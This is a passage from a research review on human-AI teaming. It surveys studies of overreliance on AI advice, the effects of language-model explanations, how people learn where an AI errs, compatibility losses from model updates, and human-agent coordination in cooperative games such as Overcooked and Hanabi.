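Another approach keeps the same explanation but changes when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes one of these designs, which asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation so that it wouldn't influence their first judgement.

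In an experiment with 199 people, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the designs also made people accept fewer correct recommendations, so part of the effect was general caution.

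Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of advice from the effect of an explanation by having participants commit to an answer before seeing each. They gave 27 people visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to work out. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again.

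| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Explanations had much the same effect on Hong and Roth's volunteers, who were predicting GPT-4's answers.

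Accuracy also stayed well below 76%, which the researchers had told participants was roughly the AI's past accuracy. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Committing to an answer first may therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance. The study had no comparison group to confirm this, because every participant committed first.

### Advice from language models

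Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 used older kinds of AI. Language models give more fluent explanations, which might be easier to check or simply more persuasive.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations mainly increased people's reliance on the AI. In the study, led from the US Army Research Laboratory, 320 people predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

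None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and in some cases the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations, which people apparently recognized as overdone, slowed them down without making them follow the AI any more than the neutral ones did.

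*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised calibrated reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not significantly change how often people corrected wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately tested people who would struggle to check an AI's answers. They showed 125 high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

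| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't quite support this. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers without increasing acceptance of wrong ones, and only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both.

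The group shown arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference from the group without explanations could easily be chance. Presenting the case against an answer is still sensible, because it gives people a specific objection to consider.

People's ratings of helpfulness were again a poor guide to their accuracy. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and their judgements were right 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

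Sources seem more useful than explanations for helping people decide when to rely on an AI. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Noticing contradictions within an explanation could also reduce overreliance. Both links and contradictions give people something to check, as Fok and Weld's rule requires.

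Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the clearest exception to Ryseff's claim. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that 60% of those answers were correct.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
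| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's own explanations, people accepted more of its right answers (89.2%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%). Their overall accuracy was 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. If the explanations had only made them defer to the AI, people would have corrected fewer of its mistakes.

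A plausible reason is that readers can check a logical argument using only what is on the page, so a bad step in the explanation can reveal a wrong answer. Results from the visual puzzles offer some support for this. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanations of the puzzles corrected 16% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not significant.

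The LSAT result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Each group had only 20 people, and no group worked without the AI, so the researchers can't tell whether people with the AI did better than people alone. Explanations of LSAT answers produced no such gain in Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, but experts had prepared those explanations.

A larger analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, mostly in newer studies than those in their first analysis. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most studies had no AI-only condition.

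In this analysis, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = .002). That seems to reverse the earlier finding, but Ryseff could accept it, because the AI was usually better than the people in the decision tasks, so explanations that made people defer to it would also have raised their scores. The analysis doesn't report a similar benefit over whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. It is also exploratory, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

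The newer results are therefore mostly consistent with Ryseff's objection. Language models' explanations often make people agree with the models more without making them better at catching errors. But his claim is too broad, because people do catch more errors when they can check what they are reading.

### Explanations studied after the decision

Ryseff's objection is about an operator who has to decide whether to accept an answer. In a debrief, the decision is over, and the team often knows how it turned out. When it does, his second reason is much weaker, because the team doesn't need the explanation to judge whether the AI was right. It can start from the error and look for its cause.

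Fok and Weld also limit their argument to single decisions, where they hold that faithfulness matters less than verifiability. They accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better model of the AI over time. Their example is a camera with automatic exposure, which tends to go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers know this, so they override it in snowy landscapes without needing an explanation. A good debrief would give operators the same kind of knowledge about when an AI fails.

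Ryseff's first reason still applies, however, because knowing that the AI was wrong doesn't reveal whether its stated reason is true. A general explanation of the aid's mistakes also led the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study to misplace their trust, so harm can also come from explanations other than the reasons people read for a particular answer while deciding.

Showing people both outcomes and explanations may not be enough either. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, people learned after each decision whether they had been right, often having just read an explanation. They made 50 decisions with the reviews and 20 with the income and student predictions, but those who saw explanations were no more accurate overall. However, nobody asked them to look for a pattern in the AI's mistakes, as a debrief would, and an average over the whole session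 could hide some late improvement.

Sometimes the team never learns how the alternative would have turned out. If an ambulance dispatcher accepts the AI's choice of vehicle 7, nobody finds out how quickly vehicle 4 would have arrived. In the debrief, as in the original decision, the team then has a fluent reason but no result to check it against. To test the reason, they would have to run the AI again on changed cases.

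Ryseff would rather have operators learn through repeated practice with the AI, but that practice would also produce errors for a debrief to examine. The team could apply the rule of committing first by using the recordings to write their own account of an error before they read the AI's explanation. The extra time matters little when nobody is waiting for a decision, and any disagreement between the two accounts gives the team something specific to check.

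## Learning where an AI errs through practice, and what an update undoes

Ryseff recommends repeated practice to teach operators where an AI is strong and weak, without explaining its reasons. They would be learning its error boundary, the line between cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong.

### A game about an AI's mistakes

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn from feedback alone which inputs an AI gets wrong. In their online game, objects moved along an assembly line and an AI named Marvin labeled each one as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so players could learn which objects Marvin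 got wrong but not how to spot defects themselves.

If Marvin has a probability *p* of being right about an object, accepting its label earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

Accepting therefore earns more on average than computing only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. When Marvin is right on 80% of objects, a player who accepts everything earns nothing on average, the same as a player who always computes.

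The researchers hired 25 people for each version of the game. Players' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as the game went on, though not steadily. In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override it on those too, but made a mistake on another small red one before she treated all small circles alike. A review that put her losses side by side might have shown her the pattern sooner.

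Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one pattern, such as red squares, than when they followed two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When all of them fell within the pattern, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100%, even if Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fitted it. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to half. Real systems are more like the second case, since they usually make some errors outside any pattern a person could name.

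The game may exaggerate that difference, because players in the last version had little to gain from learning. Accepting Marvin's label for an object outside the pattern earned them only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when the pattern covered every error. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those players may have tried but failed to learn, so the results probably make learning look easier than it is.

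Players also learned immediately whether each choice had succeeded. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, with such feedback, people matched their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. Because the right answer may arrive late or never outside the laboratory, the researchers ran a second experiment without feedback and predicted a weaker effect. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people learned from repeated feedback how to interpret an AI's reported confidence. Operators who seldom see the results of their decisions would need a debrief to supply that feedback.

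### Lessons about where the AI fails

Learning from losses is slow, and in some jobs the losses are unacceptable. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to speed up the learning with nine chosen examples. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Software picked the examples that would most help an imaginary learner who treats each new question like the most similar one it has already seen.

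In each lesson, the person first answered a question or handed it to the AI, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and which choice would have been better. Next, they saw two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, to show how far the lesson extended. Finally, they wrote a rule about when to use the AI, and could consult that rule during the test.

The 50 people who took these lessons scored 58.2 out of 100 on the test, and the 50 who took none scored 57.6. The untaught group had an advantage, because only they could see the AI's answers before deciding. Half of the taught group wrote accurate rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians.

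People who could state an accurate rule scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the taught group. Most of that advantage came from questions they answered themselves, on which they scored 73.9 against 60.6, so they may simply have been more careful readers. On questions they handed to the AI, they scored 53.4 against 50.0, although following an accurate rule would have brought them close to 100. They could state a rule without reliably applying it, like the pilots who knew facts about their automation but didn't think of them in time.

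Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, stopped asking people to work out the rule and gave it to them in plain language. Their method has four stages:

1. **Record habits.** The researchers record when people accept or ignore the AI's answers without training.
2. **Find groups of cases.** Software searches for similar cases in which these habits cost people accuracy.
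3. **Describe each group.** A language model writes a description, and the software looks for counterexamples to correct it. One description of road photographs began as highways at night. After the software found a busy city street at night that did not belong, it became uncongested highways at night.
4. **Teach.** A person tries a case from the group and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description, see how accurate people and the AI are in that group, and can browse more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

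The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition program. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people also saw advice during the test on whether to use the AI for a particular case.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
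| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and live advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, lessons and live advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in 20 photographs, and made the team more accurate than either people or the AI alone. But the plain-language descriptions may not be the reason. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method, without any descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The difference between the two groups' scores is small enough to be chance.

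The lessons did not help with exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because people had little reason to override an AI that was so much better than they were, and because GPT-3.5's explanations often indicated when its answers were uncertain.

### Why knowing the pattern may not be enough

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated the failure on exam questions. One possible reason was that the language model's errors had no pattern to teach. To check, they measured groups of questions in two ways:

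coverage = errors in the group / all the AI's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors on a large set of maths problems, 30 of them on linear equations. If it also solves 40 linear equations correctly, that group has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.75 (30 errors to 40 correct answers). A useful lesson needs both figures to be fairly high, because a lesson with low coverage prevents few errors and one with a low error ratio warns people away from many correct answers.

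Stringham and colleagues considered a group of problems worth teaching if the AI got at least one in three wrong (an error ratio of 0.5 or more). On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so an operator who learned that pattern perfectly would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of its errors. Grouping the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but the result suggests that lessons could become less useful as models improve and their remaining errors become more scattered.

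Finding the patterns automatically was also difficult. The method from the 2023 study did not come close to recovering the known patterns, so some of the people in that study may have learned inaccurate lessons. Another method, which gave a language model the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came close.

The researchers then ran a user study of two of the outcomes a debrief is supposed to improve. People who learned accurate patterns became better at anticipating when the model would fail, but the accuracy of the human-AI team did not improve. A likely reason is that some people recognised a probable error but could not solve the problem themselves.

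### Briefing people before they start

Developers who already know an AI's weak spots can tell users about them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The researchers told those working with an AI that it was 90% accurate overall. One group also saw a warning beside ten of their 30 cases. These ten came from two types of case on which the AI was much less accurate. Each warning gave the AI's accuracy for that type but, unlike an explanation, not the reason for its errors.

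The warnings could improve the team's accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's errors in cases with warnings and relied on it more in cases without them. An operator who knows where an AI fails has better grounds to trust it elsewhere. The benefit varied between tasks, because a warning adds little if the error is already obvious or the person can't correct it. People saw each warning when they needed it, so the experiment didn't test whether they could remember it from a briefing.

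*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a military briefing. In a simulated surveillance mission, 60 people each flew one aircraft while an AI flew another. They had to identify targets and then, at greater risk, the weapons of hostile ones. Beforehand, one group read a six-page document about how the AI worked, another flew a practice round with it, and a third did neither. After four rounds, everyone answered three questions that tested how well they could predict the AI's behavior.

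| Preparation | Average mission score | Predictions correct, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 1,275 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was significant. By the time of the test, even the unprepared group had spent 16 minutes flying with the AI, which may have let them catch up. But no group predicted the AI's choices well. The AI normally flew to the nearest target, yet when participants were asked whether it would fly to a single nearby target or a distant cluster, only 60% of those who had read the document and fewer than half of the others chose correctly. Many may have answered with what they would do themselves.

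Preparation did change how people used the AI. Its aircraft could survive more damage, and both prepared groups were quicker to give it the dangerous job of identifying weapons. People who had read the document often gave it all of that work, which kept their own aircraft safe but left too little time to earn the bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own priorities, because they had seen what it did. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and free experimentation, which seems reasonable, although they did not test the combination.

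### When a better AI makes a worse team

Operators learn where one version of an AI errs, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She still trusts the program for these patients, although it is now least reliable for them.

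The researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the earlier example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the operator recognises its 20 errors and answers those cases herself with 70% accuracy. A new version is right in 85 cases, 72 of the 80 that the old version got right and 13 of the 20 that it got wrong. Its compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9.

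| | AI alone | AI's answers kept and right | Operator's own answers right | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, errors known | 80 | 80 | 14 | 94 |
| New version, old habits | 85 | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| New version, errors relearned | 85 | 85 | 10.5 | 95.5 |

Until the operator learns the new error boundary, the team gets 8 fewer answers right in every 100 with the better AI than it did before the update. Afterwards, it gets only 1.5 more right per 100 than it did originally, so every 100 cases she handles with her old habits take more than 500 later cases to make up. If another incompatible update arrives before then, the team may never see a net benefit. With a compatibility score of 1, the team would still have gotten 94 answers right in every 100 while she kept her old habits.

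Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in the Marvin game. After 75 of 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares rather than all blue squares. These players earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they earned less than if Marvin had stayed at 80%. The players who faced new errors eventually adapted, but they had feedback after every round, which few operators can expect.

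Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such errors. The researchers trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. Every model improved, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right. Most updates to a working system would involve a smaller change in training data, so these scores are probably lower than usual.

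Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what they train a model to minimise:

total penalty = L + λD

L is the usual penalty for errors, and D repeats that penalty for cases the old version got right. The weight λ sets how much these new errors matter. If λ is 1, an error on such a case counts double. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by tailoring updates to each user, though the benefit varied widely between users. If a squadron used tailored versions, one pilot's lesson might not apply to another pilot's aircraft.

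### How long a lesson lasts

Users of commercial language models usually can't choose how the developer trains the next version, and new versions arrive quickly. Google released its Gemini Flash models 3.5 through 3.8 within three and a half months in 2026, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026). That study used language models to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. After a switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, regressions (losses of something the older version could do) were 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. How much a team loses in an update therefore depends partly on how it words its prompts.

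*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that most updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 left behaviour stable or improved it, but in 22.9% of the cases tested, the newer version met a requirement less often. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Unlike a squadron's written standards, these unstated defaults may change suddenly, so operators should write down any behaviour they depend on.

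Small losses from each update could add up quickly. A three-week cycle would bring about 17 updates a year. If each update broke 5% of the cases that still worked, and later updates never repaired them, only about 42% of the cases an operator had learned to trust would still be safe after a year (0.95 to the power of 17). If each update broke 1%, the figure would be 84%. Real losses would probably be smaller, because some later updates would repair earlier damage.

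The average also doesn't show where the new errors fall. An operator's rules of thumb remain mostly sound if an update introduces errors in 5% of cases scattered at random, but if that 5% is all the elderly patients, the rule for trusting the AI on them has become dangerous. A team should therefore calculate compatibility separately for each type of case on which it has learned to trust the AI.

A team can't rely on a signal from the model to identify the cases an update has changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined "negative flips", cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong, and found no single signal that predicted them universally. Running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results is a dependable way to find them.

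Regular debriefs could supply those cases. Debriefs tend to focus on failures, but an incompatible update makes the AI fail on cases it used to handle well, so the team would also need to save a sample of routine successes, along with the AI's inputs and the version that handled them. When an update arrives, someone could run the new version on all the saved cases and include any changes in the next brief. Cabrera and colleagues similarly suggest issuing updated descriptions of an AI's behaviour with each new model.

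The team could also use the collection to test its own knowledge. Before seeing the new version's outputs, operators would mark the cases they expected it to get right. Any case that they all marked but the new version got wrong would go to the top of the next brief.

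## Humans and AI agents adapting to each other in cooperative games

An operator's knowledge of an AI can go out of date when a developer updates the AI. In a shared task, it can also go out of date during the work, because each partner responds to what the other does. Researchers study this with cooperative games in which a person and an AI agent share one score and each has to anticipate the other, as a pilot and an uncrewed wingman would.

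### Habits that no person shares

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. They both earn 20 points for each soup. They can't walk through each other, so they easily get in each other's way in a small kitchen.

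The researchers trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others within a group of AI agents. A third type practised with a neural network that imitated human players. The researchers trained this network on recordings of about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen.

Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. Teams scored significantly higher with the agent trained on human play than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the group-trained agent (p < .01). The human-trained agent did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

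Self-play has produced superhuman agents in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an agent picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In a cooperative version, the agent picks an option worth 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner responds differently and they get 1. An agent trained only through self-play learns to rely on a partner who plays exactly as it does.

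Self-play agents settle on conventions, habits that work only if both partners follow them. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. People used both, so an agent would wait for its partner to collect soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The agent trained on human play also kept to its own route when carrying a plate to the pot, but it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

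People learned to anticipate some of these habits during play. One agent always took the same path away from the pot, even when someone was standing in the way, so players learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones, which couldn't adapt.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes training agents with partners that follow deliberately different conventions, which may be an alternative to using human data. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with one of these agents than they averaged with an expert human partner (p = .045).

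### Good scores with a partner people didn't understand

Hanabi is a card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They must play cards in the right order, using a limited supply of hints about colour or number, and the maximum score is 25. Because hints are limited, players read extra meaning into each one, and self-trained agents develop their own meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that their newest card was playable, a convention no person would guess.

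Other AI agents can't guess such meanings either. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected average scores from earlier studies, which used different test conditions.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other AI agents | With people |
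|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned by self-play) | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The rule-based agent had by far the lowest score when paired with a copy of itself, but it nearly matched the best learned agent when paired with people. Its designers built it around the way people use hints. For comparison, pairs of people on one online site average a score of 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

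Siu and colleagues then asked 29 people to play three games with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, and three with Other-Play, whose training discourages arbitrary conventions such as giving one colour a special meaning. They did not tell the players which was which. The team's score did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = .71), but people said they understood SmartBot better, trusted it more and found it more reliable. Experienced players were much harsher about Other-Play than novices were.

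Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play but still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The study measured how well people felt they understood each partner, but participants didn't have to predict its next move. The results therefore don't show that SmartBot was easier to anticipate, although that is a likely reason for the ratings. Siu and colleagues point out that human players often agree on conventions before a game and review it afterwards, much as a squadron briefs and debriefs. The experiment didn't include these discussions, and neither agent could have taken part in them.

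A larger experiment showed that people don't object to AI partners just because they are learned. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to agents trained by "off-belief learning", which starts from moves justified by the game itself rather than by conventions. The researchers describe the ratings of Other-Play and SmartBot as comparable, so the earlier gap between them may not be reliable.

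Excluding an agent that moved at random, the team's score correlated at only 0.20 with people's ratings, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. Players could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable in 43% of cases. The other presses may include subtler mistakes and good moves that people misread. A debrief would help to separate the two, because the team could review the agent's reasons with all the cards face up.

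### A partner with its decision tree on the screen

If people struggle with partners they can't understand, showing them the agent's rules might help. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using the Minecraft house-building agent that Gu and colleagues later adapted for their after-action explanation tool. The house has 89 pieces and, as in the later version, only the person can place blocks.

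In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays. One had no explanation, another had a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the third had the agent's decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted with questions. Some were about what the agent would do next or in changed circumstances, a mix of forward and counterfactual prediction.

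Both explanations improved people's understanding of how the agent was deciding. Only the tree significantly improved their scores on the questions about future behaviour.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft first built the house alone, and the researchers used their building times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices. Each person then built the house with the agent, once with each display.

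| Explanation, compared with none | Questions about future behaviour | Novices' building time | Experts' building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status phrase | No significant gain | Faster (p < .05) | Slower (p < .05, both explanations combined) |
| Decision tree | Better (p < .05) | No benefit | Slower (p < .05, both explanations combined) |

The explanation that best helped people anticipate the agent therefore did not help either group build faster. Paleja and colleagues think experts already had a good enough idea of what the agent would do, so reading about it only distracted them. In support of this, experts were faster when the display covered only the agent's choices than when it also covered the agent's guess about what the experts were doing.

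These groups are small, and the researchers divided people into experts and novices after seeing their building times, so the difference between the groups needs to be replicated. It fits the argument for giving explanations in a debrief instead of during the task, but the experiment didn't test whether people who had studied the tree beforehand would build faster without it.

People also rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree, although the agent itself was the same throughout. A team that chose a display based on these ratings would have shown everyone the tree.

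### Letting people rewrite their partner

Understanding a partner's bad habit is more useful to someone who can change it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen. A person put an onion on the central counter for the agent to collect, which saves both of them a walk. The agent had never learned to use the counter this way, and it stood still for about 80% of the remaining time. The team scored nothing. When the person gave up and copied the agent's habit of carrying everything round the ring, the team scored 40.

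The researchers assigned ten people to each of five kinds of partner:

- a decision tree that the person could edit after each round
- a decision tree that the AI revised after each round and then showed to the person
- a fixed tree that the person could see
- the same fixed tree, hidden
- a fixed neural network, trained with a varied group of simulated partners.

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the partners to pass things to each other. In the other, they could work separately but earned more for soups that mixed ingredients from both sides.

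In the second kitchen, teams whose tree changed improved their scores significantly over the four rounds, whether the person or the AI changed it (p < .01 for each). People who edited the tree also did better than those who only looked at it. People who saw a fixed tree did not do measurably better than those who had it hidden from them. This is some of the best evidence that a review between rounds can improve a team, and it suggests the benefit comes from acting on the review.

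But nobody improved significantly in the first kitchen, and in both kitchens the neural network, which no one could inspect or edit, did at least as well as any of the trees. It had started far ahead, averaging 295 points with simulated partners in the second kitchen, compared with the tree's 171. A simple hand-written strategy of sharing ingredients scored 408, and no group came near that. People who already knew about decision trees improved more with editing, and ratings of the editing tool averaged 58 but varied widely.

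### What an AI could learn from a debrief

When a person edits a tree, the AI changes but learns nothing about that person. The squadron proposal is more ambitious because each side is supposed to learn how the other decides. What the AI could learn about a person depends on where it stores the information.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a suitable case. A person in Overcooked wants to make tomato soup and collects only tomatoes. The agent ignores this and adds onions, which produces a mixed soup that earns nothing. In a debrief, the person could explain the plan, and the AI could use the explanation in three ways:

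1. **Adapt within the session.** The agent leaves the onions alone for the rest of the game, but starts the next one as before.
2. **Update a stored model of this partner.** The agent records that this person prefers tomatoes and uses the record whenever they play together. Other people's games stay the same.
3. **Retrain.** Developers add tomato-loving partners to the agent's practice games. The agent may then cope better with everyone, but its other habits may change too, as with any version update.

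*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans* recommends the third approach. *CooT* (2025) presents an example of the first, an Overcooked agent that uses its partner's recent play to adjust to them without retraining.

The second has a longer history in robotics. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes cross-training, in which a person and a robot practise their normal roles and then swap. By doing the robot's job, the person shows how they would like it done, and the robot builds a model of that person. Cross-training helped teams work together more fluently and increased people's trust in the robot. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) adds that it made the partners' mental models more similar. Swapping roles may therefore teach a robot things that people would find hard to explain in a debrief.

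Research on partners who learn from each other is often called co-learning. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed 77 reports and found that researchers use the term inconsistently. Many of the experiments had fewer than 50 participants. In one definition from the review, partners alternate between adapting their behaviour to each other and communicating to keep the behaviour that works. A debrief could serve as the communication stage, because partners may develop a good routine without noticing it and lose it just as easily.

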